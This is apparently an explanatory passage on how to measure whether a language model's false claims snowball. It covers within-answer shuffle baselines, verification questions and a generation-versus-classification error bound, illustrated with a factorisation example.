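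Comparing the error rate after a wrong claim with the rate after a right claim can show whether errors follow one another. Pooling easy and hard subjects inflates the difference, so the comparison must be within each answer. In short answers, however, this correction can make errors seem less likely after other errors even when their order is random. If an answer has ten claims in random order and two are wrong, the claim after a wrong one has a 1/9 (11%) chance of being wrong, because only one of the other nine is wrong. After a right claim, the chance is 2/9 (22%). Shuffling the labels within each answer gives the right baseline, and comparing only claims from different sentences keeps a single false sentence with several claims from counting as a run of errors.

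To identify snowballing, the evaluator has to put verification questions to the model about its own false claims, and about as many of its true claims to allow for a bias towards "No". The main pitfall is that checking a claim can be easier than producing one. For models after the first stage of training, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − corrections

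A classifier can use the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid texts and randomly chosen errors. If it misclassifies 5% of them, the model will generate errors at least about 10% of the time, even without an earlier mistake, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. The evaluator can allow for this by asking an open question in a fresh session, such as "What are the factors of 9677?" If the model invents factors there too, snowballing isn't needed to explain the false factorisation in its original answer.
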